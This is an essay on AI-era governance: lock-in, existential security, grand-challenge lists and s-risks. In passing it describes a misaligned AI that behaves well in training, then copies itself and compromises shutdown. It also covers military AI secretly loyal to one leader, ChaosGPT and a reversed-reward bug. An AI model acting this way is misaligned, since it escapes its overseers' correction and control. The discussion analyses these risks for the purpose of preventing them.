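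In such a world an AI system's goals would matter less, because it could get resources only by offering something in return. The chapter raises the problem that people might have nothing the system wanted, and answers it with comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by specializing in what they are least bad at.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or tend 100 gardens in an hour, while a person can write one report or tend ten gardens. The AI gives up one report for each garden it tends, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report, so both gain if the person tends gardens in exchange for reports. But an hour of the person's gardening replaces only a tenth of an hour of the AI's, so if AI time costs a dollar an hour, nobody will pay the person more than ten cents an hour.

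Comparative advantage therefore shows that trade can continue, but not that people could live on what they earned from it. They might do better by owning land and other things that AI systems need, as long as the systems respected their property. The chapter attributes humanity's cruelty to other animals to the lack of any framework for voluntary dealings between species. Animals had a great deal that people wanted, and people took it. The institute suggests that humans could strengthen their position with AI assistance and neurotechnology, but until then the watchers would have to protect them whether or not they had anything to sell.

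### The bans that remain

Drexler, Buterin and the Foresight Institute all hope to make aggression pointless so that fewer things need to be banned, but all of them still need some bans. Drexler suggests that if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it began, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made the organism. That is a ban on making certain organisms, enforced by worldwide surveillance, and it differs little in purpose from the preventive policing that Bostrom describes.

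Drexler acknowledges that this much power to intervene suggests "dystopian prospects", but adds that these have many other sources. Structured transparency could make the monitoring less intrusive, for instance by reporting only orders that match a dangerous sequence. The system would still have to cover every machine, including those in countries that never agreed to it, and someone would have to act on the reports.

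Defensive stability also needs a ban on new offensive weapons. Drexler writes that large-scale defences and verification together could "preclude the deployment of new offensive systems". Without such a ban, the aggressor in the earlier example could build twenty times as many missiles. The ban amounts to arms control, even if a violator gains little by breaking it.

According to the Foresight Institute's framework, voluntary cooperation could break down if one entity grew until the rest of the world was not much bigger. An AI company might reach that size through trade alone. The others would then have to restrain it by force, which would break the voluntary rule they were trying to save, or accept that it could soon ignore them.

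The labels below take these hidden bans into account. The first column covers Drexler's argument about wealth without his argument about weapons.

| Act or outcome | Paretotopia | Defensive stability | d/acc | Foresight Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conquest by a great power | Left to incentives | Stated | Implied | Stated |
| New offensive weapons | Silent | Stated | Silent | Implied |
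| Engineered pandemic | Left to incentives | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| One dominant power | Left to incentives | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Uncontrolled superintelligence | Silent | Stated, through monitoring | Stated | Stated |

Buterin's treatment of superintelligence has become stricter. In 2023 he only urged people, in general terms, not to build risky forms of it. Critics concerned with AI safety replied that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that, which would leave too little time to build the defences he proposed. In 2025 he also considered how to slow dangerous AI. His first step is legal liability, mainly for the people who use AI. But he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligence, and they are largely immune to lawsuits.

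In a passage that Windows Central quotes, he also proposes building a much stronger fallback, the capability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Chips built into industrial AI hardware would enforce the limit, as in Aguirre's plan. Buterin thinks that a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

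While it lasted, this pause would go further than the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which lets existing models keep running. It would also require someone to control the pause, and d/acc exists largely because Buterin distrusts that kind of power. One critic told him that the pause was naive without military enforcement, and that such enforcement would never happen. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that it would be a daunting task, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult to some extent. The chips would also have to be in place before the critical moment, and until then governments would have less reason to accept them.

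## Existential security: preventing irreversible choices made too early

Buterin would pause AI for a year or two to avoid a catastrophe, while the philosopher Toby Ord would postpone some decisions for centuries even after the danger had passed. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe much as Bostrom does, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or a permanent dystopia.

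Under Ord's definition, a permanent choice that is popular but disastrous, like the wish in Bostrom's genie example, would count as an existential catastrophe. The definition doesn't rule out permanent choices with good results, but people are bad at telling in advance which ones will turn out well. So besides extinction, Ord's proposal prohibits closing off humanity's options before people have thought them through.

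He proposes that humanity proceed in three phases. It would first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It would then enter a long reflection, in which people work out what they want the future to be. It would try to achieve its potential only after that reflection.

A low risk of existential catastrophe can still be too high if it never falls. *What is existential security?*, a forum post that collects Ord's passages on the subject, includes his example of a risk of 1 per cent per century. At that rate humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5 per cent as long as it has survived already. But if the risk fell by a tenth each century (1 per cent, 0.9, 0.81 and so on), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be slightly above 90 per cent. The post adds that a constant risk would also be enough if it were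 very small. One in 100 trillion per year comes to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

To stay within such a budget, Ord wants lasting safeguards as well as solutions to present dangers. But people would then have to build nearly permanent institutions before a period meant to keep everything open. *Long reflection*, a forum encyclopedia entry, includes the related objection that reducing existential risk and keeping the freedom to act on later moral discoveries may not be separate stages with one taking priority over the other.

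### The long reflection

Ord suggests that the reflection might last centuries or more, and in 2018 William MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, defends a much shorter version. According to the essay, Ord never meant the idea as an exact proposal, and it isn't realistic to freeze progress for 1,000 years while people reflect. With AI doing much of the thinking, a few years of reflection might achieve more than unaided humans would in 1,000 years.

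The essay's main argument is that every past society would have made terrible mistakes if it had settled space. Settlers a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery to other stars, and settlers today might take factory farming.

Even well-meaning people could make a badly mistaken choice. Totalism, which measures a population's value by its total welfare, might recommend creating enormous numbers of barely happy minds. Critical-level views count only the part of each mind's welfare above some threshold and subtract any shortfall. If a trillion minds each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 2, a totalist counts a gain of a trillion and a critical-level theorist counts a loss of a trillion.

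### How AGI could make a choice permanent

Many rulers have tried to fix the future, and almost all have failed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that they failed partly because they died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. AGI could remove these limits. A power that dominated the world could make a constitution permanent in four steps:

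1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give that AGI control of the army and police, or build every military and police AI to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack or accident destroys them all.
4. Reload the original regularly to check that its successors still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the United States Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it. This verification would require much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its neural weights.

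The rulers might also live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could instead design its citizens to support it, so that it wouldn't need to watch them. Even without a dictator, people who could choose their children's values might pass on the moral errors of their own time. People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could make both his faith and his wish to keep it unshakeable.

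A lasting order also has to survive surprises. Advanced AI could forecast and prevent many of them, and eventually there would be few new inventions left to upset the balance of power. Foreign rivals would be no threat if one power ruled the world, or if defences were too strong for any state to conquer another. Drexler's defensive stability could therefore preserve whatever distribution of power existed when states built their defences.

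This matters most in space, where MacAskill thinks the first group to settle a star system might be able to hold it forever. He estimates that all the energy the sun emits in a few minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He bases this estimate on personal judgement, not a model. The constitutional scheme also assumes that people can align an AGI and keep it aligned. If they failed, the AI would choose the outcome, which might still be permanent.

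### Four ways to keep options open

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes delaying events that could commit civilization to one path. The first he discusses is autocracy. A leader could seize power with military AI secretly loyal to one person, so MacAskill would require AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and would have armies buy it from several suppliers. He would also give people in existing autocracies communication tools that are hard to censor. He would try to stop any single country from dominating the world, because even a democracy could turn autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens as workers or soldiers.

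Governments should agree on rules for space before anyone settles it. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that claimed enough of the solar system could outgrow all its rivals without attacking them. MacAskill suggests restrictions that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had started, or once the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the Earth's. Governments would give up little by agreeing to these now. He admits that governments don't seriously discuss such restrictions, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

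He also wants important laws and treaties to expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after a set amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements and began to negotiate definitive ones after five years. The definitive agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

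Slowing the intelligence explosion itself is the hardest of the four. Software progress is difficult to regulate, and a country that broke an agreement might overtake its rival before the rival noticed. MacAskill still sees some hope, because an economy that doubles every six months would threaten the people who currently hold power. He also thinks spies would probably detect cheating, which would let each side respond before it fell too far behind. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says he thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible.

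Some of these measures conflict. A country with a large lead could slow down without being overtaken, but the lead could also give it the dominance that MacAskill wants to prevent. He suggests spreading power within the leading country, or giving the lead to a coalition of democracies or a global project. A rival outside the arrangement would have little reason to trust these protections.

### Viatopia and the case against putting existential risk first

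MacAskill used to promote the long reflection with Ord. His Forethought essay on viatopia treats that reflection as only one possible waystation, partly because reflection with superintelligent help might not take long. Formally, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50 per cent of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An outcome is a society's whole history, so a bad process can count against a good result.

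This definition is broader than the word suggests. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction 0, a society with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of extinction qualifies, because its expected value is 60. A society permanently locked into a future worth 55 also qualifies.

The prohibitions on catastrophe and lock-in come instead from MacAskill's provisional list of features a viatopia might have, which includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible. For people who don't think value can be measured in this way, he suggests requiring a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The society with a 40 per cent chance of extinction would not meet this requirement.

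In expected value terms, a small permanent loss can also outweigh a small risk of extinction. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi use this to argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that people acting for the impartial good should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They imagine a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but whose authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent less valuable forever. If a future with neither the government nor extinction is worth 100, rejecting the government has an expected value of 99 and forming it has an expected value of 95. Following Maxipok would still mean forming it. On these assumptions, it would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent.

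Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to expect this and find none of them convincing.

- Good civilizations might all converge on the best future, as Bostrom has suggested. But an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it.
- Value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. But suffering does not seem to have such a limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they were.
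- The best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that nothing else counts. But different groups could divide up space, and only some of them might use their share well.

Suppose humanity survives with probability *P* and divides up the resources of space, with a share *s* going to groups that use them in the best way. If all other uses are worth nothing, the expected value is *P* × *s*. When *P* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.3, raising *P* by one percentage point adds 0.003, while raising *s* by one point adds 0.009. This doesn't show which would be easier to raise.

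A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about this argument, replies that Maxipok may be a valuable heuristic even if its strong form is false. That seems right when a policy makes extinction less likely without closing off other options, but the heuristic gives the wrong answer in the world government example. The numbers in that example are invented, though, and a real government would find a 5 per cent loss over the whole future much harder to estimate than the risk of a terrorist attack.

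| Act or outcome | Ord | MacAskill and Assadi | Viatopia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| Permanent dictatorship | Stated, as unrecoverable dystopia | Stated | Implied |
| Settling space before reflection | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| Perpetual laws made early | Implied | Stated | Implied |
| A small permanent loss of value | Silent | Stated | Silent |

### What a ban on lock-in locks in

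A ban on irreversible choices would need an enforcer, such as the night watchman, and the enforcement could itself become permanent. MacAskill wants viatopia to be stable enough that its structures "cannot be easily overturned", which is a mild form of lock-in.

A reviewer in Prospect, a British magazine, supports MacAskill's general approach of protecting meta-values such as reason, reflection and empathy instead of particular moral views. These meta-values aren't neutral, though. If a religious community believes its scripture has settled how everyone should live, a permanent commitment to open debate decides that question against the community. MacAskill observes that people with almost any ideology could think it reckless not to lock in their values. A liberal, for example, may not want to leave fascists a way back to power.

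One reader of the viatopia essay asks whether society should keep its options open forever. That would avoid a mistaken final choice, but it would also prevent society from promising lasting rights to anyone, including digital minds that might need them.

A ban on lock-in is therefore itself a form of lock-in, but it can fix much less in place than the lock-in it prevents. Later generations are far freer under a rule they can amend with a large majority than under an AGI that its owners keep restoring from the original copy.

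### What waiting costs, and who ends it

Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. Humanity would therefore lose about two millionths of its potential by reflecting for 10,000 years.

An existential catastrophe during the wait is a much greater danger than the loss of receding galaxies. At a risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would have a 63 per cent chance of such a catastrophe during those 10,000 years. Even at one in a million per year, the risk would come to about 1 per cent, or 5,000 times the loss from receding galaxies. A long wait risks little only after humanity has achieved existential security, which is a good reason for Ord to put security first.

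Waiting might also make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could undermine rationality and the capacity for moral progress. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* would rather reflect and expand into space at the same time, because long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody tests them against experience. But people could test many ways of living on Earth, where others could learn from the failures and stop them much more easily than they could call back a fleet of probes.

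Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, rejects the proposal altogether. A reply in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes the disagreement to values, arguing that Hanson isn't trying to make the long-term future good by present standards and so sees the costs of a long reflection without its main benefit. That may explain his position, but people who share present values can still worry about stagnation.

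More time might not be enough. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that the deeper problem is that humans aren't safe, and that neither a pause nor more thinking necessarily fixes that.

Someone would also have to decide when people had reflected enough. Another reader of the viatopia essay objects to MacAskill's use of "we", arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to have such a discussion and that even the most enlightened disagree. A third asks whether an aligned superintelligence would be better suited to answering these questions. It might be, but people would still have to agree on which system to trust.

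Requiring unanimity to end the reflection would let one holdout prolong it indefinitely, while a majority vote would give each faction a reason to end it as soon as its own view was ahead. It may be better to have no single end and to reopen each major decision on its own schedule.

### Recognizing an irreversible choice

MacAskill prefers a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under it, a feature of the world locks in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that moment and significantly less afterwards. He rejects the more obvious definition, a state that society cannot leave, because the future is fixed just as firmly if rulers could change course but never will. He concedes that "notable" and "significant" do not set a precise threshold.

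A treaty could hardly use that definition as a trigger, because almost every large decision makes some long-run outcome less uncertain. MacAskill thinks even the American founders may have shaped the very distant future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on their ideals, though nobody could have known that in 1787.

The point of no return can also pass unnoticed, because no single step toward lock-in has to look permanent. MacAskill describes a government that is likely to keep power for ten years. It uses that time to secure another 20 years, then uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

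A usable rule would therefore need triggers that states can observe, such as launching a probe out of the solar system, putting an AI in command of an army, or passing a law with no expiry date. Such a rule would miss slower changes, such as parents choosing their children's values one family at a time. It could also cause an irreversible loss, because a country that obeyed it might lose nearby star systems forever to a rival that didn't.

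### A 50-year treaty and a perpetual one

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty that divides the resources of the solar system between them and bans engineered pathogens, with an AGI to enforce it. One version ends after 50 years unless both countries renew it, and the other is perpetual.

The perpetual division of resources is the kind of choice that Ord and MacAskill want to postpone. It has the same flaw as the imaginary treaty of 1700 in the night-watchman essay, since it would bind people who had no say in it. The perpetual ban on pathogens is much easier to defend, because it rules out almost nothing that anyone would miss, and existential security requires lasting protection of this kind.

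A 50-year term could be too long for the treaty. Intelsat's members replaced their interim agreements after nine years, and in 50 years MacAskill's imaginary government would have completed its ten-year and 20-year terms and be halfway through its 40-year one. If progress stayed ten times faster than usual, the treaty would last through the equivalent of 500 years of change. If the treaty favoured one side, the other might be too weak by the end to refuse the renewal terms it was offered. Jefferson assumed that a new generation would take over, but leaders who had stopped ageing might be renewing their own treaty.

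Some of what happens during the treaty's term can't be undone when it expires. A probe launched in the first year at close to the speed of light would be almost 50 light years away when the treaty ended. Even a temporary treaty would therefore have to ban settlement beyond the solar system for its whole term.

With an expiry date, either country could also threaten to let the pathogen ban lapse unless it got a larger share of the solar system. The countries could avoid this by keeping the ban in force until both agreed to change it and letting only the division of resources expire. Neither side could then make new claims until they reached another agreement. Even so, the side that already held more would have less reason to reach one quickly.

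## Grand-challenge lists: dangers beyond misaligned AI

A treaty on pathogens and the solar system would address only parts of two of the ten grand challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the challenges to arrive in quick succession because they think AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

### How a century could fit into a decade

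The argument is that AI research effort can grow much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent a year. When the paper appeared in March 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers that companies could run by 25 each year, an increase of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate. This growth makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, total effort grows at nearly AI's rate.

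MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for diminishing returns, both because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and because each additional researcher working in parallel contributes less. In their model, fitting a century of progress into a decade takes about a 600-fold increase in total research effort. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment. Their most cautious scenario assumes that training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and that AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining acceleration of its own development. Even then, a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency and a 1,000-fold gain in computing power combine to give a ten-million-fold increase. That is far below the ten-billion-fold minimum they give when summing up, but still 1,000 times their requirement.

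The argument is weaker on physical bottlenecks. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that mathematics, computing and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. But mathematical progress alone would not launch a fleet of space probes. For that they rely more on an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots and factories, and output doubles every few years or even months. They admit that present robots are about as dextrous at general work as an extremely drunk person. Faster research might be enough for AI-assisted coups and propaganda, but a scramble for the solar system probably needs the robots too.

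### Sorting the ten challenges

A challenge implies a prohibition if the harm comes from an act that somebody could stop, and a task if it comes from a failure to act. Several of the ten challenges imply both.

The first danger is AI takeover, in which a misaligned system could behave well in training, then copy itself and compromise the means of shutting it down before anyone noticed. A stabilizing order would have to prohibit letting such a system loose. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect some people to misalign AI deliberately, as the creators of ChaosGPT tried to do shortly after GPT-4 came out. A law could forbid this directly.

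Highly destructive technologies also need bans. One deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar, so an aggressor might build them all in secret. Fusion power and missile defence are harder to ban because they are useful. Fusion power equal to half the sunlight that reaches the Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees, but preventing this requires only a cap on output. Truly effective missile defence could let a nuclear state strike first without fear, and a rival that expected this might attack before the defence was ready. This is a problem for Drexler's plan to build overwhelming defences, at least until both sides have them. The category also includes tasks such as stockpiling protective equipment and installing far-UVC lamps against airborne disease.

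Armies of obedient machines are one way AI could concentrate power. A ban on AI-assisted coups would cover a leader who used them to seize power, but not a company that bought the best sites for electricity generation before anyone else saw their value and filed patents on an unprecedented scale. Each step might be legal, and the harm would come from their combined effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add the task of spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

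Most of the mechanisms for value lock-in also have good uses. A "treaty bot" that enforces an agreement between two countries might end an arms race, or it might bind them forever, even after both regret the agreement. AI surveillance could find people plotting a coup or a plague, but it could also find dissenters. Banning these tools would give up their benefits, so the order has to prohibit making their results permanent instead.

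The proposals for AI agents and digital minds are mainly tasks rather than prohibitions, because nobody yet knows what to forbid. If every AI instance had a vote, most political power would go to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. But denying any representation to beings with moral standing also seems wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest banning a few designs, such as simulations of living people without their consent, but they think the priority for now is research into which rights would be desirable. Ordinary agents also need rules, such as whether a country must hand over a rogue agent that has crossed its border.

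MacAskill and Moorhouse propose clearer prohibitions for space. They would allow missions beyond the solar system only with broad international consensus. They would also restrict claims on the solar system, because such a claim could be worth far more than the land Russia gained between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia's territory grew 50-fold in that period, partly through better military technology, and much of its present power comes from that land.

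New competitive pressures are difficult to prohibit because no single party causes them. A country that ignores pollution can outgrow one that doesn't, and the more careful country may lower its standards to keep up. States could instead agree on minimum standards. Blackmail is an exception because a specific party commits it. A group that values many lives, including its own members', can't credibly threaten to release a plague, so the technology to make one favours groups that don't value those lives.

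Epistemic disruption, meaning damage to society's ability to reason, also calls for more than enforcement. AI could help people design false beliefs that spread as effectively as the libel that Jews murdered Christians for their blood, which persisted for centuries. An enforcer could ban such beliefs only by deciding what is true, and it could do even less about people who become so wary of AI persuasion that they ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building better tools for checking claims. They cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

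Abundance is an opportunity that could be missed. A century's worth of progress could more than double average incomes, and robot labour could raise them much further. But a few people might keep most of the gains, or governments might hold growth back with regulation. An enforcer with a long list of bans could therefore also hold growth back, even by enforcing them as intended.

The last heading, unknown unknowns, leads to no prohibition or specific task. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most future technologies may be ones nobody has imagined. To forbid them, an enforcer would need the kind of open-ended mandate that Bostrom's preventive police would need. The paper recommends institutions that can adapt, which is sensible but hard to write into a treaty.

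### What two other inventories add

More than a year earlier, Lukas Finnveden compiled Forethought's inventory, *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024). It deliberately leaves out alignment and has five headings: governance during explosive growth, epistemics, digital minds, cooperative AI, and backup plans for misaligned AI. The backup plans are for a world in which people have failed to align AI or keep it out of power, so a prohibition on AI takeover has already failed and can no longer help. These plans aim to give the misaligned systems somewhat better dispositions.

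The series' governance article, Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), proposes bans to slow progress. One would forbid a country or company to start an intelligence explosion unless another had already started one or most other nations agreed. The first exception is dangerous because a government that wrongly suspected a rival of having started one could use it to justify starting its own. Another ban would limit technological and economic growth to five times its 2023 pace, which would spread the century of progress over 20 years.

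Finnveden also considers a norm against doing anything specifically because someone else doesn't want it. Such a norm could help an enforcer decide what counts as extortion, but he asks whether it would also prohibit sanctions and criminal justice. It probably would, since both rely partly on threatening people with what they don't want.

In January 2026 Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a list with a different emphasis in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared around 2027. He groups the dangers under five headings: autonomy, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and indirect effects.

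Amodei's main addition is unemployment, which he treats as a danger in itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss workers' falling share of income as a cause of concentrated wealth. Amodei repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also worries about whether people will find purpose once their work has little economic value.

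Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings, and most of the essay's prohibitions are among those remedies. Amodei would absolutely ban using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would allow autonomous weapons, because democracies may need them, but he wants safeguards so that a handful of people can't run a drone army alone. He would also deny China advanced chips and give a coalition of democracies the lead. Under MAIM, rivals might treat that lead as a bid for dominance and try to sabotage it.

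The table shows where each inventory deals with the ten challenges and with the two subjects that Amodei emphasizes.

| Subject | Finnveden | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | Backup plans only | Autonomy |
| Highly destructive technologies | Governance | Misuse for destruction |
| Power concentration | Governance | Seizing power; economic disruption |
| Value lock-in | Governance, in part | Seizing power, in part |
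| AI agents and digital minds | Digital minds | No heading for their welfare |
| Space | No heading | No heading |
| Competitive pressures | Governance; cooperative AI | No separate heading |
| Epistemic disruption | Epistemics | Seizing power; indirect effects |
| Abundance | Governance | Mainly in a companion essay |
| Unknown unknowns | No heading | Indirect effects |
| Job loss | Governance, briefly | Economic disruption |
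| Human purpose | No heading | Indirect effects |

### Why a list of dangers should be long

People may discover an omission from a list of dangers too late to correct it. If in 1925 a world authority had listed everything it must prevent, the list would not have included nuclear weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that with progress ten times as fast, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission. In that time the authority would have had to notice the gap, agree on an amendment and enforce it against states already building the bomb.

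For example, the paper expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one had stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. If negotiators leave out interstellar settlement because it sounds like science fiction, the omission could last until probes are ready to launch.

A long list also makes it easier to see when a measure against one danger could worsen another. Merging all AGI projects into one would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but would concentrate power. Giving digital minds rights might leave them less reason to seize power but could rule out some methods of aligning them. Amodei warns that an overreaction to bioterrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. A planner whose list contained only bioterrorism would have no reason to consider that risk.

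### Why a mandate should be shorter

None of this shows that one authority should enforce the whole list. An enforcer responsible for all ten challenges would have to inspect laboratories, limit private fortunes and decide which kinds of persuasion are acceptable, so it would no longer be minimal. It might also become one of the dangers it was meant to prevent, because MacAskill and Moorhouse include global government among the lock-in mechanisms.

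Each addition also makes the mandate harder to agree on. Amodei raises the possibility that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. China's government would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that said so, even if it would accept one against engineered pathogens. Amodei is skeptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI but sees some chance of it on bioweapons, since even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

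It therefore makes sense to keep a long list of dangers to watch and a short list of acts that the enforcer may stop. Someone would have to move items from the first list to the second in time. Finnveden suggests a constitutional convention, perhaps with 1,000 members drawn from nations in proportion to population, that would meet once AI reaches some level of capability. Its first round might last a year, during which the world would go through a decade of change if events moved at ten times the usual pace.

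The case for a global authority is strongest when one country's failure harms others that can't protect themselves. Pathogens cross borders, and one country's claim on the solar system leaves less for the others. But a country can tax its own AI companies to support the unemployed even if its neighbours don't, though it may lose some companies to them. By this test, states would handle much of the long list, including the treatment of digital minds, since cruelty to those minds need not harm any other country. Anyone who thinks the suffering of digital minds could outweigh everything else on the list will find the test too narrow.

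## Suffering-focused values: what they add to the list and what they drop

Suffering-focused ethics is an umbrella term for moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Some people with such views hold that suffering could outweigh everything else on a list of dangers. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most of these views allow that other things matter too.

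*Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) describes several versions of this view. Strong negative utilitarians care only about minimizing suffering, while weak negative utilitarians also value happiness but generally put suffering first. Other philosophers set limits instead of comparing totals. Ohlsson, for example, holds that nobody may benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if doing so would result in someone else's death or unbearable suffering. Knutsson and Vinding themselves find it plausible that nothing has positive value in itself, so that a life can at best be free of flaws.

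An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, says that an s-risk must exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, so even factory farming does not qualify. For scale, DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020. Baumann's 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*, as Rozas (2023) summarizes it in *Review of the book*, argues for prevention because s-risks are not negligible and present actions could make them more or less likely.

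A future can be mostly happy and still contain suffering on this scale. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, imagines a population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999 per cent are extremely happy. The remaining 10²⁴, far more people than Earth could ever hold, live in extreme suffering. Someone who simply adds up happiness and suffering might still call this future superb.

### Three routes to an s-risk

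Suffering could be a by-product of something useful, as it is in factory farming. Future owners of vast computing power might force digital minds to work, or run detailed simulations of evolution in which the simulated animals feel pain. Baumann adds that evolution's use of pain suggests that learning may be more efficient with negative signals, and that sufficiently complex learning systems might suffer from them. DiGiovanni thinks this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default if it is very easy to build useful minds that don't suffer, but that otherwise some owners may not bother to do so.

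People or AIs could also cause suffering deliberately. Sadists and people bent on revenge already exist, and a dictator with advanced technology could act on such motives indefinitely. An AI might acquire similar motives by accident. DiGiovanni describes a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in teaching an AI to care about suffering but get the direction wrong. An AI indifferent to suffering could not fail in this way. In a low-stakes example of a reversed goal, OpenAI trained a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it optimize for them instead.

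Conflict between powerful agents is a third route. Baumann and DiGiovanni both class it with deliberate harm, but none of the parties has to want anyone to suffer. In an escalating war, one side might try to make the other yield by threatening the worst outcome it can think of, and then carry out the threat.

Baumann also considers suffering that arises without any powerful agent, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets, but he finds it less worrying because there is no sign that such life is common. He calls all his scenarios informed guesses and thinks they might together make up only a small fraction of s-risks.

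### Why executed threats move up the list

The main source on the conflict route is Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. It concerns cooperation failures, which include destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. People with narrow but powerful AI tools could also cause such failures, even without misaligned AI.

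One of Clifton's examples shows why fighting is wasteful even for the winner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each value a territory at 100, that each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won, and that the stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning. War is then worth an average of 50 to the stronger country and 10 to the weaker. If they instead trusted a simulator to pick the winner at the same odds, those averages would rise to 70 and 30, so both would gain by not fighting.

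War could still happen if the countries can't commit to the result, or if they have private information about their strength and reasons to lie about it. If the weaker country believed that its chance was 60 per cent, it would value war at 40 and refuse a draw worth 30. More capable AI could help with both problems, but it could also greatly increase what the parties lose when bargaining fails.

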